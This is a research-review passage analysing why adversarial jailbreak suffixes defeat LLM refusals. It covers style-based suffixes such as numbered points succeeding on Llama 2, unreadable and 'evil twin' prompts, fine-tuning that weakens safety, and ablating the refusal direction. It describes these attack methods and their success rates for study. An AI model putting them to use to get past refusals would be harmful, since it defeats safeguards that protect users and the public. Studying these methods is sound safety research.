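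The hypothesis-only test has no ready counterpart for chatbots either. It worked because the task guarantees that a hypothesis alone can't determine the answer. No part of a chatbot request comes with a similar guarantee, since even the tone can be fair evidence of what the user intends. A researcher would first have to decide which part shouldn't matter, such as the style or layout, and then test whether it predicts refusal.

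## Can harmless style patterns act as jailbreak suffixes?

Researchers can test whether a chosen pattern works as an attack, even though a chat model's refusals don't come with labels that they could match words to. Zhao and colleagues fitted a suffix that makes a model reply in a harmless style, such as verse, then added it to harmful requests to see whether the model would stop refusing.

Zhao and colleagues first posted this study in October 2024 as *Adversarial Suffixes May Be Features Too!*. An early version looked for styles only in successful attacks that used embedding suffixes, which don't correspond to any text. The published version, *Unleashing the Unseen*, also looks for styles in token suffixes. It appeared in March 2026 in the Findings of EACL, a European conference on computational linguistics. The figures below are from the published version.

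### From a style to a suffix

The researchers built two sets of harmless prompts and replies, one with replies written as poems and the other with replies written as numbered points. They filtered out harmful material, so neither set contained examples of a model complying with a request it should refuse. For each set, they then ran an automated search for a single suffix that would make the model reply in that style to any prompt.

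Zhao and colleagues added each suffix to 500 harmless prompts and measured how often the replies had the intended style, judged both by GPT-4 Turbo and by hand. They call this share "transferability", but "style rate" is a clearer name because the measure doesn't concern transfer between models. They also added each suffix to 520 harmful requests, and GPT-4 Turbo decided which attacks had succeeded and scored each reply from 1 (no harm) to 5 (full compliance). The table gives the results for token suffixes, with style rates as judged by GPT-4 Turbo.

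| Model | Suffix | Style rate, harmless prompts | Attack success rate | Average harm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Poem | 88.4% | 0.0% | 1.00 |
| Llama 2 7B | Point-by-point | 87.0% | 67.8% | 3.64 |
| Mistral 7B | Poem | 77.0% | 66.8% | 2.74 |
| Mistral 7B | Point-by-point | 88.4% | 88.3% | 4.32 |

The hand counts of style agree with the automated judge to within three percentage points in every row.

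On Llama 2, the poem suffix and the point-by-point suffix impose their styles on harmless prompts about equally often. But the poem suffix gets no harmful requests answered, while the point-by-point suffix succeeds on about two-thirds of them. A suffix can therefore capture what Zhao and colleagues call a feature, and control how a model writes, without changing whether it refuses.

The embedding suffixes gave the same split on more models. Each cell shows the style rate on harmless prompts, then the attack success rate.

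| Model | Poem suffix | Point-by-point suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 96.4%, 3.8% | 98.4%, 99.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 85.4%, 5.4% | 94.4%, 93.6% |
| Vicuna 7B | 95.6%, 91.8% | 97.8%, 98.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 94.4%, 89.0% | 99.0%, 98.1% |

Both Llama models resist the poem suffix but not the other one, which is evidence that a harmless style can defeat well-trained refusals. Vicuna and Mistral resist neither suffix, but their results are weaker evidence about style because these models refuse less firmly to begin with.

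Each cell in these tables describes the single best suffix the search found, so a zero could reflect an unlucky search. That seems unlikely for the poem suffix, since the embedding version also had very little effect on two Llama models. The success rates also don't reflect differences in what the model wrote. The poem suffix on Mistral counted as successful on 66.8% of requests, but the average harm score was 2.74. On the judge's scale, a 3 means that the reply engages with the request without being glaringly inappropriate.

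### Why points and not poems?

Zhao and colleagues describe the point-by-point style as a strong feature that can dominate the model's safety training. If strength means how reliably a suffix imposes its style, it can't explain why the two suffixes differ as jailbreaks, because the poem suffix imposed its style just as reliably on Llama 2. If strength means how well a suffix defeats refusals, the explanation is circular. Either way, something else about the two styles has to account for the difference.

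One possible explanation is the training data. Chat models often answer practical questions in numbered points and seldom refuse in that form. Numbered points would then work like the format cue in the earlier invented example, which mostly appeared with answered requests. Verse might be too rare in the tuning data to act as a similar cue. Meta has not published Llama 2's chat training data, so outside researchers cannot count how often each format appears.

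The poem experiments of Xiao and colleagues make it more plausible that harmless style patterns can act as jailbreak suffixes. The larger the share of harmless training examples that matched a style, the easier the model became to jailbreak in that style. Verse can evidently become a jailbreak cue if a model sees enough of it alongside ordinary answers. The tuning data of the OLMo models are public, so researchers could test this properly by counting how often answers and refusals come in each style, predicting which styles should make effective suffixes, and checking those predictions.

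A second candidate is the opening of the reply. A numbered reply begins with "1.", which is naturally followed by the first item of an answer, whereas a poem has no fixed opening that commits the model to answering. GCG works by getting the model to begin with an agreeing phrase, and a numeral may have the same effect. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several proposed reasons why safety training is fragile, including that it mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply.

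The opening account, in which a suffix works by changing how the model's reply begins, is compatible with the features hypothesis, because in the model's training text a numbered opening does lead to an answer. But the pattern would then be in the reply, and the suffix would only trigger it. Any other suffix that produced the same opening should work about as well, whatever the style of the rest of the reply.

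The two sets of harmless replies also differed in more than layout, since the replies in numbered points were plain, informative explanations and the poems were lyrical. A suffix fitted to the first set may have captured something like "give a direct, useful answer", which is very close to compliance. Fitting a suffix to plain, informative replies written in ordinary paragraphs would help separate the effect of layout from that of helpfulness.

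Xiao and colleagues compared how seven model families respond to harmful requests that ask for a style in ordinary words. The style wording raised compliance most in the Mistral family, and its effect was smaller or even negative in the Llama and Gemma families. Zhao and colleagues' tables show the same order of models, which mildly supports a common cause. But ordinary style wording does little to Llama models, while the point-by-point token suffix succeeded on 67.8% of requests to Llama 2. The suffix either conveys the style much more strongly than words do or carries something besides the style. Testing a readable request for numbered points on the same 520 harmful requests would be a useful comparison.

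### Styles in suffixes fitted to harmful replies

In their second experiment, the researchers looked for styles that nobody had introduced deliberately, whereas in the first they had introduced the style themselves. They fitted suffixes to harmful requests paired with compliant replies, which made the method an ordinary jailbreak attack. Then they added the suffixes to harmless prompts and read the responses.

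Several suffixes gave the replies a recognizable style. The table shows four of them, all tested on Llama 2, with style rates from the automated judge. The BASIC suffix made the model write its answers, including health advice, like programs in BASIC, an old programming language.

| Style of the replies | Kind of suffix | Style rate, harmless prompts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullet points | Token | 78.6% | 77.8% |
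| BASIC program | Embedding | 54.6% | 89.6% |
| Repetition | Embedding | 54.2% | 90.2% |
| Storytelling | Embedding | 28.6% | 93.5% |

The bullet-point suffix is the most persuasive of these. It consists of real tokens, and the search found a style very similar to the one the team had deliberately built in the first experiment. It has the same success rate and harm score as the best token suffix the team's method produced for Llama 2, so it is probably that suffix and not an oddity picked from a long list. For comparison, the best of 1,000 GCG suffixes succeeded on 76.7% of the same requests.

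Zhao and colleagues suspect that the bullet points come from the harmful data, which often involve step-by-step instructions. If so, the search copied a style that was already in the replies it was fitted to. That would still show that an attack can exploit a style without anyone intending it to. One would expect this method to pick up style because it fits the suffix to whole replies. GCG aims only at an opening that agrees to the request, so it is less likely to pick up the style of what follows.

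The BASIC suffix is harder to explain as a copy, since harmful replies have no obvious reason to look like BASIC programs. The repetition suffix, by contrast, may not produce a meaningful style. One sample reply about staying healthy repeats its introduction and then advises "Stay is to drink plenty of water." Malfunctioning language models often write repetitive, ungrammatical text, so a suffix that exploited a bug might well produce it.

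The storytelling suffix is evidence against the idea that suffixes work through their style. It produced stories for 28.6% of harmless prompts (23.8% by the hand count) but jailbroke the model on 93.5% of harmful ones. If it produced stories at the same rate on harmful requests, at least 65% of those requests got a harmful answer with no story in it. The same calculation gives at least 35% for the BASIC and repetition suffixes. These figures are rough because the style may be stronger on harmful requests. Still, the storytelling suffix seems to have worked mostly without its style, and a suffix can also impose a style without jailbreaking the model, as the poem suffix did.

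Zhao and colleagues admit that some suffixes produced no style they could observe, and say that these suffixes may have no feature or may have one they failed to recognize. This is fair, but it makes the hypothesis very hard to refute, because a suffix with no visible style doesn't count against it. It would be useful to know what share of all successful suffixes impose a style, but the paper reports only that "multiple" did.

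### Reading influence from the final hidden state

The team also tried to measure whether the prompt or the suffix controls the reply. A network's final hidden state is the list of numbers in its last layer from which it computes the probabilities of the next token. Zhao and colleagues recorded this state for the prompt alone, for the suffix alone, and for the prompt followed by the suffix. They compared the lists with the Pearson correlation,

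r = cov(X, Y) / (σX · σY),

where cov(X, Y) is the covariance, which is positive when the two lists tend to rise and fall together, and σX and σY are their standard deviations. The result is 1 if one list is a stretched or shifted copy of the other, 0 if they have no linear relation, and −1 if one is the mirror image of the other. When the combined state correlates more with the prompt's state than with the suffix's, they say that the prompt dominates.

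| Suffix added to a harmful prompt | Prompt alone vs. combined | Suffix alone vs. combined |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningless row of punctuation marks | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| GCG suffix made for that prompt | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Poem (embedding) | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Point-by-point (embedding) | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| BASIC program (embedding) | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Repetition (embedding) | 0.30 | 0.89 |

The prompt dominates with the poem suffix, which left Llama 2's refusals almost intact, while the suffix dominates in the cases where the attack worked. One caption in the paper contradicts this by assigning the high values for the BASIC and repetition suffixes to the prompt and the low ones to the suffix. The plots and the running text show the reverse, so the caption's subscripts seem to be swapped. The fine-tuning results contain a similar slip. They list one success rate as 0.09%, but a single success among 520 requests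 would be 0.19%.

The correlations match the outcomes but explain less than they seem to. The final hidden state determines the next token, which here is the first token of the reply. If the model opens with the same refusal with or without the poem suffix, the two states must produce similar predictions, so a correlation of 0.95 is unsurprising and mostly reflects the fact that the model still refused. Zhao and colleagues use the correlation to explain why the point-by-point suffix succeeds, but it could equally be a by-product of the success.

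The second column needs particular care. Three lists of numbers can't have just any correlations with one another. If the combined state has correlation a with the prompt's state and b with the suffix's state, then the prompt's state and the suffix's state must themselves correlate by at least

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

For the poem suffix, a = 0.95 and b = 0.54, so the correlation between the model's state after the suffix alone and its state after the harmful prompt alone is at least 0.513 − 0.263 = 0.25. If that correlation were about 0.57, which the formula allows, it would explain the whole 0.54, and the suffix would have contributed nothing. This explanation fails for the point-by-point suffix, because the correlation would have to be 0.78/0.47, or about 1.66, and no correlation can exceed 1. That suffix therefore changes the state in a way that the prompt can't account for.

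The low values in the first column also do not show that the prompt has only a limited effect on the reply, which is what Zhao and colleagues infer from the BASIC and repetition suffixes. These suffixes succeeded on about 90% of requests, and the judge's instructions required an unambiguous instance of the harmful behaviour requested. The model could not have met that standard without using the request. The prompt may have little influence on how the reply begins and still determine its subject, because the model keeps reading the prompt as it writes.

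A few extreme values can also largely determine a Pearson correlation. They may strongly affect the correlations for the point-by-point and BASIC suffixes, whose plots have horizontal axes reaching about 40 and 50, while the axes in the other plots stop near 10.

Even a perfect measure of influence would not settle whether a suffix is a feature or a bug, because a suffix that exploited an accident in the network would also pull the final state away from the prompt's. The GCG suffixes in the table had no known style, yet their correlations look much like those of the point-by-point suffix.

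### Harmless training data

In the third experiment, fine-tuning on harmless data in a strong format, such as numbered points, weakened models' refusals much more than fine-tuning on random harmless data did. Verse was again an exception, since it weakened Llama 2's refusals less than the random data did.

Earlier work had reached a similar result. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes a 2024 study that searched for the harmless fine-tuning examples that most weaken a model's safety. The examples it found tended to contain lists, bullet points or mathematical formats. The search did not start from a chosen format, so its result is some independent evidence that format matters.

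Other evidence points the opposite way. In *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models on harmless medical, programming and science data, using either the original answers or the same answers rewritten as itemized lists. They then measured how often the models gave unsafe replies to harmful questions, with and without jailbreak attacks. In 17 of the 18 comparisons, the models trained on itemized answers gave fewer unsafe replies. For Llama 3 on the science data, the unsafe rate under attack was 36.7% before fine-tuning, 57.3% after training on the original answers and 32.2% after training on the itemized ones.

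A safety-trained model did the rewriting, so it may have changed more than the layout. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that writing in points overrides safety by itself. Li and colleagues think that models prefer some answer formats, probably because of their earlier training data, and that fine-tuning in a preferred format does less damage. If so, a format's effect depends on the model's earlier training. The hypothesis about suffixes needs the same qualification, because a cue's usefulness also depends on the data.

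Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals without any special pattern in the data. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) compared fine-tuning on random harmless examples with fine-tuning on examples whose gradients conflicted least with the model's safety training. The chosen examples weakened refusals less, but models trained on them still complied with more than 52% of harmful requests. The paper concludes that generic drift, the change that any further training causes, is enough to disrupt refusals substantially.

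That limits what we can conclude about suffixes from the third experiment. Fine-tuning changes the network's weights, and refusals may become less frequent simply because the new data contain none. A suffix doesn't change the weights, so this can't explain why suffixes work. The difference between data in points and random data is evidence that format matters in training, but it doesn't show that suffixes exploit the same association.

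### Does finding a style show that suffixes are features?

In the first experiment, the high style rates are almost guaranteed, because the search looked for a suffix that produces poems. The attack success rate is surprising, because nothing in the harmless data trained the suffix to defeat a refusal. In the relabelled-image experiment, by contrast, the attack chose the alterations to fool a classifier, and a new network trained on the altered images learned useful information from them. Zhao and colleagues did not run an equivalent test. They fine-tuned their models on replies in a visible style, not on altered requests with misleading labels.

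"Feature" also has a different meaning here. Ilyas and colleagues used it for predictive properties of the input, but in this argument it refers to properties of the output, such as verse or numbering. Reliably producing verse does not show that a suffix is a feature in the original sense, since an adversarial change can reliably make a classifier answer "gibbon" whether it exploits a feature or a bug. The argument would still need evidence that strings like the suffix, or internal patterns like the one it triggers, accompanied answers in the model's training data.

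The same shift also complicates the comparison with images. Zhao and colleagues say they focus on "robust benign features", which people can identify, whereas the image claim was about features people can't see. Their finding about visible styles may be true and important, but it doesn't address those invisible features.

The correlations for the two harmless styles, and the BASIC, repetition and storytelling results, also all come from embedding suffixes, which nobody could type. A search over free vectors can reach states that no sequence of words produces, and those states need not correspond to anything in the training text. On Llama 2, the point-by-point suffix went from 67.8% success as tokens to 99.4% as vectors. The token results remove much of this concern for the first experiment, and for the second they remove it for the bullet-point suffix.

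The experiments establish the weaker of the paper's two claims, that people can design jailbreak suffixes from harmless style patterns. On Llama 2, a token suffix fitted only to harmless answers overcame refusals on most harmful requests, nearly as many as the best GCG suffix. Before the experiment, it was reasonable to expect that a jailbreak had to come from a search for harmful replies.

The failure of the poem suffix also supports their case, and they could have made more use of it. They present the features hypothesis as an alternative to the view that suffixes work because strange text falls outside what the model's training covered. But the poem suffix was made in the same way as the point-by-point one and changed the model's replies to harmless prompts just as reliably. If any odd string that influences the model could switch off refusals, the poem suffix should have done so too.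 So, at least on Llama 2, it matters what kind of reply the suffix pushes the model toward, which fits the features account better than its rival.

Researchers could extend the second experiment to ordinary attacks by adding a random sample of successful GCG suffixes to harmless prompts and counting how many impose a style. Since GCG does not optimize for style, a high count could not be an artefact of the fitting.

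## Can models learn from text that people cannot read?

For images, the strongest evidence for the hypothesis was that new networks could learn from relabelled adversarial pictures. The closest experiment with text is in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (Duan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). They turned ordinary instructions into strings that look like gibberish, fine-tuned language models on those strings, and tested the models on readable instructions.

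### Making an unreadable version of a sentence

Duan and colleagues treat a strange string as equivalent to a readable sentence if models can translate it back. Let S be the readable sentence. An automated search looks for the string x that makes the sum

Σ log P(S | x, t)

as large as possible. P(S | x, t) is the probability that a model writes S when it receives x and a task t, such as a request to translate x into ordinary language. The sum runs over several models and tasks, which discourages strings that only one model can decode. The search begins with the words of S in shuffled order and some added punctuation, then swaps tokens one at a time.

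The results look like gibberish because the search starts from scrambled text and the objective doesn't reward text for being fluent or for being hard to read.

The unreadable texts are also closer to ordinary language than they look. One of the paper's examples starts from "Carly collected 7 starfish with 5 arms each and one seastar with 14 arms." All twelve distinct words appear in the unreadable version, out of order and mixed with fragments of code and unrelated words. In another example, about a company's new packaging initiative, the French for "new" and a German word for packaging material replace some of the English. A patient reader could probably work out both, but the paper reports no test of whether people can.

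### Can models use the strings?

Duan and colleagues first gave models an unreadable passage followed by a readable question about it. One set of passages stated facts about invented companies and people, so models couldn't answer from memory. The other set came from easy school mathematics problems. The researchers tested the two models used in the search and five others, including GPT-4o. As a control, they gave the models the scrambled text that the search had started from. The table shows average accuracy.

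| Passages | Models | Readable | Scrambled words | Unreadable version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | Two used in the search | 93% | 48% | 90% |
| Invented facts | Five others | 98% | 54% | 80% |
| Mathematics | Two used in the search | 74% | 16% | 31% |
| Mathematics | Five others | 88% | 27% | 54% |

The test on invented facts is fairly easy to pass. One question is which company launched a certain initiative, and answers are checked only for keywords, so a model can succeed by picking out the one company name in the string. Accuracy drops much further on the mathematics problems, where the model must work out what each number refers to.

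The most informative comparison is with the scramble, which contains every word of the original. Models still did much better after the search replaced some of its tokens with apparent junk, so some of that junk must help, perhaps because it includes related words from other languages or restores part of the original order. The five models not used in the search also improved, so the gain is not limited to the two that were.

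A further control kept only the most influential 30%, 50% or 70% of the words in each mathematics passage. Accuracy never rose above 28%, even with random tokens mixed in, while the unreadable versions reached 41% to 75% on the same four models. This suggests that keywords alone are not enough, although the control also removes information that the unreadable versions keep. In the starfish example, the 70% version omits the number 14, so no reader could work out the number of arms.

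### Training on unreadable instructions

The training experiment used LIMA, a set of about 1,000 carefully chosen instructions with answers. GPT-4 shortened the instructions because the originals were too long for the search. Duan and colleagues then replaced each shortened instruction with an unreadable equivalent, left the answers unchanged, and tuned three pretrained models on the result. They compared each tuned model with a version of the same pretrained model tuned on the readable, shortened instructions. For each of a set of ordinary instructions, a language model judged which of the two replies was better, with a correction for length. A win rate of 50% means the judge preferred neither model overall.

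The models tuned on unreadable instructions won 49.78% of the time for Llama-3-8B, 47.13% for Gemma-2-9B and 52.22% for Llama-3-70B. The average is 49.71%, which matches the figure in the abstract but not the 48.82% in the running text.

The team also tuned models with random tokens in place of the instructions, and with no instructions. The paper shows the win rates for these controls only in a chart, but it gives exact scores on MixEval, a collection of questions with known answers.

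| Pretrained model | Readable | Unreadable | Random tokens | No instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.557 | 0.547 | 0.499 | 0.516 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.605 | 0.605 | 0.526 | 0.582 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.760 | 0.748 | 0.627 | 0.631 |

For the two smaller models, readable instructions add only 0.041 and 0.023 to the score from answers alone. On the multiple-choice questions, Llama-3-8B did better without instructions (0.579) than with readable ones (0.545). Readable instructions help the large model much more, adding 0.129, and unreadable ones add 0.117. This is the paper's best evidence that the models learned something from the unreadable instructions.

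### How much the answers teach by themselves

The answers in this training set are readable and correct, and a model can learn a great deal from them alone. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) tuned two pretrained models on the LIMA answers with the instructions deleted. These models won 43.3% and 43.7% of comparisons against the same models tuned on both instructions and answers, while the untuned models won 2.4% and 4.7%. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) also removes the instructions, to isolate what models had already learned about them in pretraining.

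Hewitt and colleagues think that a pretrained model has already learned which answers go with which instructions but rarely produces text that looks like an answer. They tested this by comparing the probabilities a model gives to an instruction's own answer and to the answer to a different instruction. The untuned Llama-2-7B gave the right answer a higher probability 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% after tuning. In their view, tuning on answers makes all answers more likely, and what the model learned in pretraining determines which one it gives. Even tuning only on poems raised Llama-2-7B's win rate to 22.9%, and the tuned model could write recipes and biographies when asked.

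A win rate near 50% is weak evidence of how much the unreadable instructions contributed, since a model can reach 43% without any. The two studies used different models, so the difference between their figures is only a rough guide to that contribution.

The same problem weakens the parallel with images. An image label only names a class, whereas an answer in LIMA is a passage of fluent text, and a model can learn from the answer alone. Unlike the image networks, the language models also started from pretrained weights, and pretrained models could use some of the unreadable mathematics passages without tuning. Given eight readable examples, Mistral-7B correctly answered 38% of questions about the unreadable passages and Llama-3-8B 42%, compared with 71% and 87% for readable passages.

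### Leftover words and missing controls

A separate problem is that the strings inevitably contain tokens left over from the original sentence, as Duan and colleagues acknowledge. They report that performance was much worse when they removed those tokens from the search and started without them, but they give no figures.

Unlike the visible content in the fixed-target images, which pointed to wrong answers, the leftover words in LIMA point to the right ones. The training experiment doesn't control for this, because its comparisons, random tokens and empty instructions, contain none of the original words. Tuning on the scrambled instructions would have been an obvious control, and the researchers had already used scrambled text in the question-answering tests. If models tuned on scrambled instructions also won about half the time, the search would have added nothing to the training.

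A closer copy of the fixed-target experiment would use strings whose readable words come from one instruction but which models translate as another. The researcher would pair each string with the answer to the translated instruction. A model that learned from the readable words would then learn to answer the wrong question.

Another result suggests that models can also learn something from the strings that readable text doesn't teach. The team tuned models on unreadable mathematics problems and tested them on new unreadable problems. These models averaged 31.8%, compared with 20.6% for models tuned on readable problems and 14.5% for models tuned on answers alone. They may have learned patterns specific to this kind of string, or they may only have got better at ignoring clutter. Tuning on scrambled problems with random junk would help separate the two explanations.

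*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an effect that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats, then have it continue sequences of numbers. A "student" model tuned only on those numbers sometimes shows a preference for cats too. The training text contains no readable trace of the trait, so this case is closer to the relabelled images than LIMA is. But the student picks up a quirk of its teacher rather than a pattern that holds in ordinary text. The 2026 paper's title attributes the effect to LoRA, a common method that tunes a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

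### Do models filter out the noise?

Duan and colleagues propose that a model filters out the irrelevant tokens and infers the meaning from the rest. To test this, they deleted each token in turn and measured how far the model's final internal state moved. Deleting a token from the original sentence generally moved it further than deleting one of the others. When they decoded the model's middle layers into words, some of the scrambled keywords appeared in a more sensible order. They also found that a model's internal states for the readable and unreadable passages became more alike as it processed the question that followed. This last result is weak evidence because both inputs end with the same question, so the states might well converge anyway.

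If the filtering account is right, models learn from the part of the string that people can read and discard the rest. That would undermine the comparison with images, because Ilyas and colleagues found that networks learn from the part of an image that people can't see.

Other research suggests that filtering is at best part of the story. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, searched for unreadable prompts that have the same effect as a given readable one. They sampled replies to the readable prompt p* and looked for a prompt p that made those replies likely. Their measure of the remaining difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

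d(p* ‖ p) = E[log P(reply | p*) − log P(reply | p)],

where E is the average over the replies that the model gives to p*. It is zero when the prompts produce exactly the same distribution of replies. For one prompt about the problems that AI could cause, the twin scored 4.3. A readable prompt that GPT-4 reconstructed from the same replies scored 14.0. If these are natural logarithms, a typical reply is about 74 times less likely under the twin than under the original, and about 1.2 million times less likely under GPT-4's fluent version.

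The garbled tokens in the twins also affected the model's behaviour. Melamed and colleagues had expected that a few recognizable words determined this behaviour and that the model could ignore the rest. But when they replaced single tokens with a placeholder, the behaviour generally changed more for the twins than for the readable prompts.

Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, reached a more mixed conclusion by deleting tokens or replacing them with many different real ones. In 208 ten-token prompts for Pythia-6.9B, a model without chat training, they could delete about a fifth of the tokens without changing the output. They could replace some of the remaining tokens with hundreds of unrelated ones, but others only with near-synonyms, such as "Irish" for "Ireland". The last token was almost impossible to replace. Ordinary prompts showed the same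 pattern, and on average 61% of their tokens could be deleted. For the one chat-tuned model they tried, they could shorten only 27% of the prompts.

### Transfer of the twins

The twins also transfer to other models. Melamed and colleagues made 100 of them on Vicuna and tested them on several models, using GPT-4 to judge whether each reply faithfully answered the original prompt. Replies got the top rating for 71 of the twins on Vicuna, 75 on Gemini Pro, 62 on GPT-4 and 36 on Claude 3 Haiku. Because the twins worked at least as well on Gemini Pro as on Vicuna, they are unlikely to depend on a quirk of Vicuna.

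But the search for these twins started from GPT-4's readable reconstructions, and the examples in the paper often keep words that reveal the prompt's topic. For example, the twin of a prompt about aerating soil still contains "aerate soil". Other models may succeed only because they can read those words.

An experiment with the Pythia models avoids this problem because its searches started from arbitrary tokens. These models differ in size but learned from the same data in the same order. Prompts made on large models worked very well on small ones, but those made on small models worked less well on large ones. Transfer was lopsided, as it was between Llama 3.2 and Qwen, so shared training data can't be the whole explanation.

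### Strange strings with familiar parts

In *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou (2024; James Zou, not the Andy Zou who led the work on GCG) drew a conclusion closer to the coverage account, on which safety training doesn't extend to gibberish inputs. They used GCG to find gibberish prompts that made Llama 2 and Vicuna produce specific harmless and toxic sentences. Toxic sentences were no harder to obtain than harmless ones. On the smaller Llama 2, the search succeeded for 55% of toxic sentences, 40% of sentences from Wikipedia and 29% of news headlines.

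Some of this difference may be unrelated to safety training, since the toxic sentences were also among the most predictable, and predictable text was easier to obtain in general. A second comparison is harder to explain this way. When given a readable prompt to repeat a sentence, Llama 2 rated the toxic sentences the least likely of the four kinds, as expected after safety training. After the gibberish prompts, it rated them the most likely. Cherepanova and Zou suggest that the models may not be effectively aligned for out-of-distribution prompts, those unlike anything in their training.

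The prompts look out of distribution, since the model assigned them probabilities as low as those of random tokens. Removing one token broke more than 70% of the prompts that had worked. But they had some structure, and the model's internal representations of them clustered apart from those of random strings. Prompts for Wikipedia sentences often contained "wiki" or "Wikipedia", although those words never appeared in the sentences. Text near the word "Wikipedia" tends to read like an encyclopedia, so the search had apparently found a real association in the training data.

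A string can therefore be unlike any training text as a whole and still use patterns from that text. The clearest evidence comes from Rakotonirina and colleagues, who counted how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in the Pythia models' public training data. Most pairs inside the gibberish prompts never occur there, but the pair formed by the prompt's last token and the output's first token is about as common as pairs in ordinary text.

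Rare tokens may work differently. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) found that optimized prompts use tokens that are rarer in the training data than those in natural prompts. They suggest that these tokens may be undertrained and so give the search a stronger signal. A model's response to a token it has hardly seen may be more an accident than something learned from a pattern in the data, which would make it closer to a bug.

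None of these prompts is a jailbreak suffix. Duan and colleagues searched for strings that preserve a meaning, while a GCG suffix only has to make the model begin its reply by agreeing. Cherepanova and Zou's experiments are the closest to jailbreaks, because they also targeted a fixed output.

### Would adversarial training make suffixes readable?

Adversarial training changes what attacks on an image classifier look like. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) reports that an ordinary network's gradients look like noise, while those of an adversarially trained network line up with visible parts of the picture. People may even see the adversarially trained network's adversarial images as examples of the target class. According to *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020), gradients line up this way even when training guards against only very small changes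 to the image and adds little robustness.

The equivalent test for text would be to train a language model adversarially, search for suffixes that work against it, and check whether they are easier to read. If ordinary suffixes exploit patterns that people don't notice, and adversarial training stops the model from relying on those patterns, the suffixes that still work should look more like language. Searches of the research literature found no such test, though one may exist.

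The result could be misleading, because adversarial training on gibberish suffixes could teach a model to refuse whenever it sees gibberish. Only readable attacks would then be left, whatever the original suffixes had exploited. To prevent this, the training could include harmless requests with equally strange strings attached, which the model should still answer. The search for attacks should also have no preference for fluent text. When Melamed and colleagues added such a preference to their search for twins, the prompts became more readable but matched the originals less well.

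## Do suffixes act on representations that models share?

Researchers can also study how suffixes work by looking inside the models. If separately trained models represent requests in similar ways, a suffix that interferes with those representations could work on many requests and transfer between models, even if it looks like gibberish to people. Most of this research starts from the refusal direction, a direction in a model's activations that tracks and partly controls whether the model refuses.

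### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found such a direction in each of 13 open chat models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and recorded its activations after the request ended, before it wrote any reply. For a given layer and position, the candidate direction is the difference between two averages,

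r = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless),

where μ is the mean activation over the requests in a group. This gives many candidates per model, so the researchers tested them on separate requests and kept the one that controlled refusal best without changing much else.

Suppose a model had only two activations, which average (5, 2) on harmful requests and (1, 2) on harmless ones. The difference between these averages is r = (4, 0). Removing this direction from a harmful request at (5, 7) leaves (0, 7). Adding r to a harmless request at (1, 7) gives (5, 7), the harmful request's original activations.

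Without intervention, the models refused almost all of 100 harmful requests. When the researchers removed the direction throughout the network, the models refused less often and gave unsafe answers. When the researchers added the direction during 100 harmless requests, the models began to refuse those too. For example, Gemma 7B refused to explain how yoga benefits physical health, saying the information could be dangerous.

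The two interventions show that the direction causally affects refusal, but they provide less evidence about what it represents. The researchers chose the direction for its effect on refusal, and they acknowledge that it could represent "harm" or "danger", or nothing with a simple name. They also caution that larger or proprietary models may work differently.

### What suffixes do to it

Arditi and colleagues then examined one jailbreak suffix in their smallest model, Qwen 1.8B. They ran each of 128 harmful requests with no suffix, with the jailbreak suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. Activation along the refusal direction was high with no suffix, and the jailbreak suffix reduced it to about the level of harmless requests. It stayed high with random suffixes, so the extra text alone does not explain the drop.

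They traced part of the drop to attention, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each layer has several attention heads, which can draw on different tokens. The eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction normally drew on the request. With the suffix present, they drew on the suffix instead and contributed much less to refusal.

That result came from one suffix and one small model. In their study of suffix transfer, Ball and colleagues later saw a similar pattern in four models. The three most successful suffixes for each model greatly weakened the refusal direction, while the three least successful barely changed it.

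It is less clear whether suffixes make a harmful request resemble a harmless one inside the model, or leave the representation of harmfulness intact but stop it from causing a refusal. Separate 2023 work led by Andy Zou found that suffixes hardly altered this representation in Vicuna, and Arditi and colleagues note the contrast with their own result. Both results could be true, since the directions the two studies measured may not represent the same thing.

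### "Bugs that induce features"

If refusal in a model depends entirely on this one direction, every successful suffix has to weaken it, whether the suffix exploits a pattern in the training data or an accident of the network. In that case, finding that successful suffixes weaken the direction doesn't favour either explanation.

Nakkiran's non-transferring images illustrate the same point. To fool the network they were made for, the images must have acted on whatever it had learned about planes from real photographs, yet a new network trained on them learned nothing useful. Similarly, holding an ice cube against a thermostat can turn on the heating because the thermostat measures temperature, but the ice cube is no evidence that the room is cold.

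*Between the Bars*, a 2024 NeurIPS workshop paper, describes jailbreaks found with gradients as "Bugs that induce Features". The strings are highly out of distribution, even compared with baseline prompts very similar in meaning, but their effect on the model's activations is structured. Clustering without labels can separate jailbreak prompts from the baselines, and changing a model's activations, without any training, can make it more or less susceptible to jailbreaks.

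*Between the Bars* uses "feature" in the interpretability sense, to mean an understandable change inside the model, and "bug" to mean text unlike anything the model normally sees. Neither word means what it did in the debate about image models. Unusual text can still contain familiar parts, as the gibberish prompts for the Pythia models did. The clustering result is weak evidence about why jailbreaks work, because the oddness of the text alone might separate the two groups.

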